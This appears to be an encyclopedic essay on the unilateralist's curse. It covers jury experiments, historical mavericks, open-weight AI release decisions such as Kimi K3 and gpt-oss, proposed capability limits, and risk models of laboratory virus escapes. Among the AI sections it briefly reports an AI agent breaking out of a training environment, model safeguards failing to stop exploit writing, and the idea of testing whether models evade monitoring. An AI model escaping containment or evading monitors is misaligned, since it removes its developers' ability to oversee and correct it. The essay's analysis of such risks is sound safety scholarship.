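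Rational caution is a poor substitute for communication. When 15 actors each receive a yes-or-no signal, it lets through 43% of bad initiatives, compared with 1.7% under a majority vote. It even does worse than the tallest-decides rule, under which one person decides and is wrong 25% of the time about good and bad initiatives alike. In the bell-curve model, thresholds beat that rule because estimates differ in strength and only actors with very favourable ones go ahead. With yes-or-no signals, all actors with a favourable signal have equally strong reason to act, so who goes ahead is random.

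Communication can remove much of the difficulty. *Convicting the Innocent* assumes that jurors do not talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication to a similar model and finds general conditions under which jurors can do no better than vote sincerely. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. This suggests that the power to act alone is much less dangerous when actors compare their evidence first.

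### Whether people reason this way

In some experiments, people do seem to consider when their own choice will matter. Guarnaschelli and colleagues tested the jury theory in 2000 with groups that could not communicate before voting. Individual votes followed the strategic reasoning fairly well, but the theory predicted group verdicts less well.

Experiments on bidding are less encouraging. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports average bids from experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. A buyer made an offer to a seller who already knew what the item was worth, so the seller's acceptance was evidence of its value. In one version, a rational buyer would have bid about 3.00, but people bid 3.78 on average. In another, where ignoring this evidence leads to bids that are too low, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When the evidence made no difference to the best bid, they bid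 2.03, almost exactly the right amount. This suggests that people could handle the rest of the problem but largely ignored what they could infer from the seller's acceptance. Experience may help, since Hendricks and colleagues found in 2003 that firms in American federal auctions bid much more rationally.

The most direct test of the curse is *It Only Takes One*, a 2024 preprint by Lewis and colleagues. They found that people usually acted too readily on their own information, although some held back because they didn't want to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava has since turned the economic game from the preprint's fifth experiment into a computer simulation.

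People seem to make better group decisions when they can talk first. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) gave each member of a three-person committee a signal that was 60% accurate about whether a hidden state was red or blue. Members sent one another messages and then voted. Everybody earned money if the committee was right, but each member also earned a smaller bonus for voting red, whatever the true color. The experiment used two bonus sizes. In theory, the larger one should have made the messages worthless under majority voting and led the committee to choose red every time. But members mostly told the truth and voted with the majority of messages.

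Committee members greatly overestimated how often their own vote would decide the result, which Breitmoser and Valasek attribute to a general tendency to overreact to new information. This error, rather than careful strategic reasoning, helped the committees succeed because it made an honest vote seem more valuable than the bonus. The same tendency would probably hurt actors who could not communicate, since it would lead them to trust their own signals too much. Sharing information and voting therefore look like safer remedies than expecting each actor to make the right adjustment alone.

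### Mavericks in the historical record

The principle of conformity would have discouraged some people we now admire. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and concede that much progress came from mavericks their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 version they admit, with some embarrassment, that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds more examples, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

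Some of these examples are poor tests of the principle. The Nazis and the slaveholders were not well-meaning people estimating the value of a rescue, so their opposition was no evidence that Schindler or Tubman was making a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues similarly question whether many others could have done what Galileo did and whether everyone involved sought the common good. Semmelweis is a harder case, because the doctors who rejected his advice presumably also wanted their patients to live.

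History may also make acting alone seem to succeed more often than it does, because people may remember the successes better than the failures, particularly if successes were rarer but more dramatic. The examples in the essay are all people who turned out to be right, so they cannot show how many others were equally confident and wrong.

But suppose acting alone has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations that would still leave a case for the principle, one of which is luck. Many independent gambles would probably not all succeed by chance, but centuries of innovation may have amounted to one large bet on science and technology. If so, a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it appears, because the successes were not independent.

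The other explanation is that people used to be too obedient, and the curse partly corrected for this by producing more independent action. If past success was luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting excessive obedience, removing it could make matters worse wherever people are still too obedient.

### Existing pressure to conform

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that obedience is still common. People who disobey may lose funding, promotion or friends, and in some countries their freedom. Many also conform without any threat of punishment. Crosetto and Filippin (2017) describe an experiment by Goeree and Yariv in which people could choose to see either an informative private signal or a record of other people's choices that contained no useful information. A large fraction chose the record. This kind of deference does not improve decisions,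 because the people being copied may have no useful information.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle of conformity makes sense only where the curse is stronger than the existing pressure to conform. They suspect that this is now true of science, where originality wins prizes and the authority of the Church has faded. Their evidence is thin, and the balance probably differs between fields.

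Armstrong suggests a way to identify the fields where the curse matters most. Many institutions already expect individuals to be too optimistic. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug on a computer should usually pass it on for testing even if it shows signs of side effects, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but the failures are seldom disastrous, and society benefits from the ideas that succeed.

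Extra caution matters more where no such safeguards exist. Armstrong names three situations: small chances of extreme harm, weak regulation and new technologies. When critics challenged research that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on ordinary safety reviews, often by colleagues with similar priorities. Armstrong sees no reason to think such reviews can handle a small risk of a pandemic. Leaded petrol shows the danger of weak regulation, because governments in the 1920s had no effective way to detect and control pollution. Armstrong places future AI in all three categories.

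*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the risks of dangerous technologies are already widely understood, and that well-meaning people are at most a small part of the problem. It prefers arguments about specific harms to a general rule against acting alone. But an actor who has misjudged a specific harm will probably find the argument about that harm unconvincing, and the restraint of other well-informed people may be the only sign of the mistake.

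Conformity may also weaken the judgments the group relies on. If people stop thinking for themselves, a majority vote counts the same opinion many times. One reply to the essay recommends combining independent thinking with collective action, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. This may be hard in practice, because people who must always defer to the group have less reason to work out their own view.

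### Ellsberg and the choice of voters

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Many officials had access to the papers, and Bostrom and colleagues presume most thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed the principle and imagined a vote among these officials, he would apparently have stayed silent.

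Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include more people. The American public and opponents of the war abroad might well have supported the leak, even though they could not have carried it out. There is also reason to discount the officials' opinions, since some had taken part in the policies the papers exposed. Their silence may have reflected self-interest as much as an honest estimate of the common good.

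Including outsiders in the vote is difficult because they do not know the secret, and telling them would settle the question before they could vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret and had to decide whether everybody else should learn it. But the person who wants to act is also the one imagining the vote. An optimist could easily imagine a sympathetic public, and the curse would return.

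Limiting the vote to capable actors has problems of its own. If three actors could launch a project and two of them favour it, a vote among the three would approve it even if nearly all of the millions of people it would affect were opposed. Capable actors may also be unusually enthusiastic about the project, because people who thought it was a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. For example, a vote among geneticists who can build a particular virus would leave out those who avoided the work because they thought it too dangerous.

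In other cases it may be right to exclude a capable actor from a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept a majority decision, but the fifth wants to vote and intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote would give it influence over the others without requiring any sacrifice, while excluding it might encourage nations to accept majority decisions in future.

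Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open and note only that capable actors are often the easiest group to identify. A group can reduce the problem by agreeing on who votes and by what rule before anyone knows which initiatives will come up. Ellsberg had no such agreement, and a secret vote among officials would have been a poor way to decide whether the public should learn what they were hiding. The case also raises the wider concern that better coordination may strengthen groups that are already powerful.

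### Actors who want the harm

None of these remedies restrains an actor who wants to cause harm. Such an actor has no mistake to correct and no reason to respect a majority vote, and sharing information could help an attack succeed.

Suppose 1,000 actors could cause a disaster, and 990 of them mean well and follow the principle so successfully that they never cause it. If the other ten want the disaster and each independently has a 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 9.6%.

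## Deciding whether to release an AI model

A company that publishes an AI model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot take the decision back, because anyone can copy them. If several companies have models of similar ability, any one of them can make this choice for everybody. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for this decision. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one after minimal evaluation.

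Here the initiative is publishing weights at a given level of capability, V* is what publishing them would be worth to the world, and N is the number of developers with such a model. N usually starts small and grows as competitors catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the gap in 2025 at a few months. Suppose four developers reach a capability whose release would be worth -1 on the scale used earlier. If each honestly follows its own estimate, there is a 50% chance that at least one publishes.

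### Public benefit and private interest

A well-meaning developer can have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Casper, who works on safeguards for open-weight models, thinks such models spread power more widely and make a great deal of safety research possible. A developer who weighs these benefits against the risk of misuse behaves as the model of the unilateralist's curse assumes.

Developers also have interests of their own. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, its stated aims were to speed up the adoption of advanced AI and promote research on artificial general intelligence, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Wide adoption of K3 may benefit the world, but it also serves Moonshot's own interests. Governments have a stake too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note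 in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the US government sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable.

A developer that gains a private benefit b from publishing will publish when V* + d + b is above zero, so the chance that it publishes a harmful model becomes 1 - F(-V* - b). With V* at -1 and b at 0.5, this chance rises from 16% to 31% for one developer, and the chance that at least one of four developers publishes rises from 50% to 77%. Optimism of the same size would have the same effect, but a developer that knows a release is slightly harmful and publishes for profit isn't making an error that could be corrected.

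Self-interest can also explain restraint, since a company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, whatever it thinks of the danger. Its decision to withhold them is therefore poor evidence that publication would be harmful, and the principle of conformity depends on this kind of evidence. Public arguments for restraint can be doubted for the same reason. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes a commentator who took American labs' lobbying against open-weight models as a sign that they feared the competition.

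### OpenAI's delay in July 2025

On 12 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an indefinite delay to the company's planned open-weight model, citing safety concerns. Newsio's *Alibaba-backed Moonshot releases new Kimi AI model* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with Moonshot's release of its open model Kimi K2. Moonshot says K2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on two benchmarks.

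OpenAI wanted more time for safety tests before releasing its model gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples) to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous the result was. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

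Testing of this kind reduces the error d, which is one of the best things a developer can do about the curse. But OpenAI compared its model with what others had already made available, so its decision depended on their decisions, whereas the basic model of the curse assumes that each developer judges independently.

The comparison with existing models is partly sensible. If a similar model is already public, one more adds little harm, and V* for the second release is close to zero. Closed models are a weaker benchmark, because their developers can monitor users and cut off access. Small increases in danger can also compound if every developer reasons this way. Suppose each allows itself to publish a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, because it doesn't consider 10% a substantial increase. After ten releases the danger is 2.6 times the original level, and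 after twenty, 6.7 times, although nobody decided that an increase of that size was acceptable.

Developers who watch one another could also learn from one another's tests, but only if they published them. Casper found little consistent reporting of safety work among the developers of popular open-weight models, which makes it much harder to learn why a rival thought a model safe than to see that the rival released it.

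OpenAI was once nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, a worry that Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls "misplaced". This shows that a developer can underestimate the value of releasing a model as well as overestimate it. The GPT-2 case is weak evidence about later models, which can do far more.

### Kimi K3 and the value of a few months

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) recorded in *27th July 2026* that it met that deadline. Moonshot reported that K3 outperformed every open model and most closed ones across dozens of tests, but was slightly behind two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its open-weight competitors included GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, then about a month old.

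Before Kimi K3's weights were released, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking abilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* summarises the results. K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive tasks, but it beat GLM-5.2 to become the strongest open-weight model on this measure. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

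The release of K3 only partly fits the curse. Its developer published the weights while OpenAI and Anthropic, which had stronger models, kept theirs private, so one developer was able to decide for everybody. But OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons for restraint, and publishing K3 was less dangerous than publishing a model that was much better at hacking. It is also unclear whether the release did more harm than good, so the case does not show that the developer was wrong to publish.

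It is also uncertain how much difference Moonshot's decision made. When K3 launched, Axios reported that DeepSeek was expected to release an updated model soon. If DeepSeek would have published an equally capable model three months later, Moonshot brought the benefits and harms forward by three months. In the basic model of the curse, an initiative either happens or never happens, so V* has to be reinterpreted as the value of having the capability public three months earlier. That value is usually much closer to zero, whether positive or negative.

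Withholding a model can still matter even if a rival model appears a few months later. An earlier release could allow a pandemic to start in those months, and it would continue after the rival model appeared. Defenders can also use the time, for instance to improve the screening of DNA orders, as Özcan and colleagues recommend.

The argument that somebody else will release the model anyway becomes weaker when every developer relies on it. Suppose four developers could each release such a model, and each expects a rival to do so within three months. Each concludes that holding back would achieve almost nothing. But if all four held back, they might delay the release until a fifth developer caught up, which could take much longer.

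### The decision to build more capable systems

Developers face a similar choice before they have a model to release. A sufficiently capable system might escape its developer's control, and keeping the weights private would then protect no one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

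Development, unlike publication, can be interrupted. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In late November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). But a pause by one lab does not slow the others, and OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position.

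This drawback points to a different problem from the curse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. The parties can face this dilemma even when they agree completely about the danger, whereas under the curse they share a goal but disagree about the facts. Pachocki's remark fits the dilemma better, since he is a senior figure at a leading lab and thinks that no lab can safely keep up the current pace for long. Humility about one's own estimates would not solve the dilemma, because a lab that already accepts the danger still needs to know that its rivals will stop too.

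### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that evolving limits should govern how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

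If labs agreed on a limit before any of them reached it, each would find it harder to tailor the limit to its own model. A cautious lab would also lose less ground to its rivals, because they would face the same limit.

The difficulty is who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A shared limit would at least require every lab to stop and consider the same question, so *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) is too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But if each lab may decide for itself whether it is ready, the curse applies again at every limit. When four labs face a step worth -1, there is again a 50% chance that at least one of them wrongly considers itself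 ready.

An outside body could make the judgment instead. In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and that President Trump plans a ten-person oversight board. Auditors could judge whether a lab's safeguards are sufficient, but the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as telling the companies to police themselves.

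### Kaplan's criticism of the measure

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure of capability. To calculate it, a lab gives a model a text it has not seen and records the probability p_i that the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For n such pieces,

loss = -(1/n) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_n), and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so perplexity tracks the underlying progress.

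Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supported shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves at tasks such as coding by being rewarded for success.

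Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the loss figures come from OpenAI.

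*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Kaplan's concern that a limit on loss would also lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, the same number means different things at different labs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises similar objections but considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

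A crude rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, can counter the curse, but only because nobody can grow taller to get their way. A lab that wants to go ahead can get around a limit on loss by making its model more capable in other ways, so the most eager labs would regain their influence.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs. The auditors may matter more for the unilateralist's curse than the choice of measure, because even a perfect test won't produce a common answer if each lab grades its own models.

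### Shared standards and mandatory tests

A shared standard for publishing weights could help in two ways. Better tests would reduce the errors in every developer's estimates, and a common verdict would stop the most optimistic developer from deciding alone. The table shows each effect separately for four developers, using the same bell curve as before.

| How the decision is made | Release worth -1 goes ahead | Release worth +1 goes ahead |
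|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows its own estimate | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| The same, with errors halved | 8.8% | above 99.9% |
| One common verdict, with ordinary errors | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| One common verdict, with errors halved | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The third row shows the danger of a mandatory test that is no better than one developer's opinion. It prevents many bad releases but also blocks 16% of the good ones, and no other developer can correct the mistake. A government that takes over the decision therefore needs good tests as well as the authority to enforce them.

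Some of the methods needed for a shared standard already exist. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without, so that evaluators can measure how much the model helps. Some developers already specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, and a shared standard would set the same thresholds for everyone. Tests of open-weight models would also have to cover deliberately altered versions, because users can train the safeguards away.

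Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a single choice between open and closed release. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and developers might share the weights of some models only with verified users for approved purposes. Caution would then have fewer downsides, since researchers who need a model could still get it when its developers doubt that open release is safe.

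A voluntary standard doesn't restrain developers who decline to join it. Suppose five developers could each publish a model worth -1, and three of them adopt a standard that reliably stops them. The chance that at least one of the other two publishes is 29%, compared with 58% if all five act alone. The actual chance would probably be higher than 29%, because the developers most confident that their models are safe have the least reason to accept a standard that might delay them.

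### Rules that bind only some countries

A law can bind every developer in a country, and by July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government had intervened twice in the preceding five weeks to restrict or delay access to advanced models. But an American release rule would not bind the Chinese developer Moonshot, and people in the United States could download any model Moonshot published. Whether a model was released would then depend on the most permissive government rather than the most optimistic company.

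This objection is sound, but national rules can still reduce the risk. In an example with twelve developers, four in each of three countries, and a release worth -1, the chance that at least one developer publishes is 87% if all twelve decide alone. If two of the countries each replace their developers' decisions with a single national decision, six decision-makers remain and the chance falls to 65%. If the third country does the same, it falls to 40%. A single decision for all three countries would lower it to 16%. These figures assume that governments judge no better than companies and care equally about everyone.

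Governments may be worse than companies in the second respect. A country that is behind in AI may gain influence by giving models away, while a country that is ahead may call for restraint to protect its lead. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised international cooperation through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many regard as a rival to American-led efforts. Even if two competing bodies each set a common standard for their own members, the more permissive body could still determine whether a model is released.

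Governments can share information across borders more easily than they can exercise authority abroad. The British and American institutes could test a Chinese model before its weights were public, even without any power over its developer. Such tests cannot stop a release, but they can give a well-meaning developer a reason to reconsider, and they give other governments some time to prepare.

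## Malicious and careless actors: expected time until disaster

Some risks recur every year rather than coming from a single decision. A laboratory that avoids an accident this year faces much the same risk next year, and a terrorist group that fails once can try again. For such risks, we can ask how long it is likely to be before a disaster happens. As before, p can cover malice and carelessness as well as honest misjudgement.

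The hazard is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If p is the chance that one actor causes the disaster in a year, the yearly hazard with N actors is 1 - (1 - p)^N, or about Np while that product is small. Getting through y years requires Ny actor-years without a disaster, so if N and p stay constant,

P(no disaster in y years) = (1 - p)^(Ny).

The median time to disaster is the value of y at which this probability falls to one half. It equals ln 2 / (-N ln(1 - p)), or about 0.7/(Np).

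With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the median time until disaster is 69 years. The mean is longer, at 1/(Np) or 100 years, because the disaster occasionally takes much longer to happen. The chance of disaster within 100 years is 63%. Past survival doesn't change a constant hazard, so a world that has already survived for 69 years has even odds of surviving another 69.

### How long a civilisation might last

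Sotos applied this reasoning to civilisation as a whole, with N and p under different names.

To estimate N roughly, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 people with five or more papers on genetic techniques. This number is only a proxy, since most people who publish on genetics have never tried to make a dangerous virus. No database can be used to estimate p, even by proxy.

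In one of Sotos's examples, 10,000 people each have a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation. The chance of disaster reaches 1% within about 10 years, but the median time until disaster is 693 years, so the risk can seem urgent or remote depending on which figure one quotes. The table gives the median for other inputs.

| p per actor per year | N = 3,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 30,000 | N = 180,000 |
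|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 231 years | 69 years | 23 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 2,310 years | 693 years | 231 years | 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 23,100 years | 6,930 years | 2,310 years | 385 years |

Sotos predicts a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even under optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. The values in the last column match this prediction if p is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million.

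Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses the first row to calculate how much one more actor shortens the median time until disaster. Adding one actor to a group of 3,000 shortens it by 28 days, and adding one to a group of 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours.

Sotos concludes that the first superintelligent AI might make little difference, since it would be one more actor among thousands, but this holds only if its p is similar to a person's. Sotos also considers an AI with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which is equivalent to adding about 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year. Added to 3,000 such people, this AI would cut the median from 231 years to 13. Sotos argues that 50,000 people with this ability are likely to exist sooner than such an AI, but the formula can't be used to test that prediction.

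Joshua Cooper had already explored the idea with a simulation. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) proposes that we see so little evidence of alien civilisations because any species able to build spacecraft will almost immediately learn to engineer its own genetics, and some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

Sotos offers a similar answer and adds a timetable. Half of all civilisations disappear in each median period, so only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 periods. With a median of 100 years, this would take 8,000 years. The hazard would have to stay high throughout, although a civilisation that knew about the danger would have strong reason to reduce it. If some civilisations are safer than others, the survivors will increasingly be the safer ones, and the rate of loss will slow.

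### When the number of actors grows and p falls

N and p are unlikely to stay constant even for a decade. When the hazard changes over time, the chance of getting through a period without a disaster is e^(-H), where H is the total hazard accumulated over that period. The median time until disaster is the time at which H reaches ln 2, or about 0.693.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and N doubles every year while p stays the same. After t years,

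H = 0.01 × (2^t - 1) / ln 2.

This reaches 0.693 after 5.6 years, when there are 49 times as many capable actors as at the start. If N had stayed constant, it would have taken 69 years.

If p also halves every six months, it falls to a quarter of its value each year while N doubles, so the hazard halves each year. H therefore never exceeds 0.01/ln 2, or 0.0144, and the total risk over all future time is about 1.4%. The disaster will probably never happen, even though the number of capable actors grows without limit.

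The table shows how sharply the outcome changes when the two rates are nearly equal. The hazard starts at 1% a year in every row.

| N | p | Median time to disaster | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 69 years | 100% |
| Doubles every year | Constant | 5.6 years | 100% |
| Doubles every year | Halves every 13 months | 29 years | 100% |
| Doubles every year | Halves every 12 months | 69 years | 100% |
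| Doubles every year | Halves every 11 months | None | 15% |
| Doubles every year | Halves every 6 months | None | 1.4% |

How these rates compare matters more than N alone. Cutting a constant N to a tenth raises the median time until disaster from 69 years to 693. If N doubles every year, the same cut to its starting value raises the median only from 5.6 years to 8.9. The starting number still matters where p falls fast enough. In the last row, for example, ten times as many actors would raise the total risk from 1.4% to 13%.

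Neither trend could go on forever. If 10,000 people had the capability today and that number doubled every year, it would exceed the world's population within 20 years. The fall in p would probably stop too, since some accidents and some malice will remain whatever anyone does. If the hazard settled at 0.01% a year, disaster would again be certain in the long run, although the median time until it happened would be roughly 7,000 years.

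N has grown much more slowly for high-security laboratories than in these examples. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler and colleagues, 2013) cites a count from 2010 and 2011 of 38 laboratories at BSL-4, the highest biosafety level. Cohen and colleagues give 51 for 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned. At that pace the number doubles about every 30 years, so halving p over the same period would keep the hazard constant.

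Cohen and colleagues' simulation suggests that this is feasible. It models the spread of a virus like the original strain of COVID-19 after one laboratory worker has caught it. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 infections is 42%. Testing the workers weekly cuts it to 20% to 30%, depending on how sensitive the tests are and how fast infected people isolate. That would offset 14 to 31 years of growth in the number of laboratories. The reduction happens only once, so further growth would require further measures. Testing also would not help against people working outside such laboratories, whose number could rise much faster, especially with help from AI.

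### The dispute over laboratory escapes

Klotz's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health* describes an early version of the estimate for escaped viruses, in which 42 laboratories have an 80% chance of at least one escape within 12.8 years. This implies a p of about 0.3% per laboratory per year. Klotz and Sylvester's later figure of 0.2% gives a median time to a first escape of 35 years for ten laboratories.

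Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose laboratory makes bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets, argued in 2015 that such figures were far too high. The US government had recently paused funding for this kind of research, so the argument had practical consequences.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier used the same American records but counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to the registered laboratories, which makes 70,000 person-years between 2004 and 2010. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the chance of a viral infection at below 1 in 70,000 per person per year.

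Fouchier then reduced this figure to allow for the precautions in Rotterdam. He assumed that airtight cabinets, protective equipment, extensive training and working in pairs together lowered it tenfold. Vaccination lowered it by 65%, and antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure lowered it by a further 80%. The result was 1 in 10 million per person per year. Since ten people had access to the laboratory, Fouchier expected less than one infection every million years.

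An infected worker must also pass the virus on. Earlier papers had put the chance of this at 5% to 60%. Fouchier divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus, by another 100 because exposed workers go into quarantine, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. By this calculation, the virus would spread beyond an infected worker less than once in 33 billion years.

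| Input | Klotz and Sylvester | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections counted | 4, all in BSL-3 laboratories | No viral infections, treated as fewer than 1 |
| Period of exposure | 2,044 laboratory-years | 70,000 person-years |
| Reduction for special precautions | None | About 140-fold |
| Escapes or infections per laboratory per year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infected worker starts wider spread | 1% to 30% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

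Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every step. They said the factor of 10 for better equipment and training and the factor of 100 for quarantine were arbitrary. They also pointed out that many workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for these measures counts the same protection twice. They thought a factor of 5 to 8 was more realistic than 100 for how much vaccines and drugs reduce a worker's infectiousness.

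Precautions inside one laboratory also don't protect people elsewhere from a virus that leaves it by mistake. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out material that they wrongly believed to be harmless or uncontaminated, so the recipients had no reason to take special care.

Fouchier also multiplies the safeguards together as though they failed independently. In this calculation, antiviral drugs and quarantine together multiply the risk by 0.002, but both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Klotz and Sylvester quote an estimate by Merler and colleagues that an escape would go undetected 5% to 15% of the time. If exposures went unnoticed in 5% of cases, the two safeguards would multiply the risk by about 0.052, which is 26 times Fouchier's figure.

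Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the record of laboratories run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. These laboratories had three known infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which is nearly 100,000 times Fouchier's figure.

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) asked what would follow if Fouchier were right. With 30 laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 45% if p is 0.2%, 5.8% if p is 0.02%, and 0.03% at Fouchier's value. Klotz thought even 0.03% was too high. If one escape in ten led to a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 4,200, or 14 a year for each laboratory.

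Klotz also questioned what "once in a million years" means, and found a 63% chance of an infection within that time. This is a fair warning to readers who take the phrase as a promise of a million safe years, but Fouchier made no error. His figure is the average wait, and any constant hazard has a 63% chance of causing a disaster within its average wait.

Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that "just over a handful" of laboratories had done such work, all with rigorous precautions. The number of laboratories matters much less than the disagreement over p. Assuming six laboratories instead of 30 would lower Klotz's 45% to 11%, whereas using Fouchier's p would lower it to 0.03%. Fouchier also conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the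 viruses, and that safety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out.

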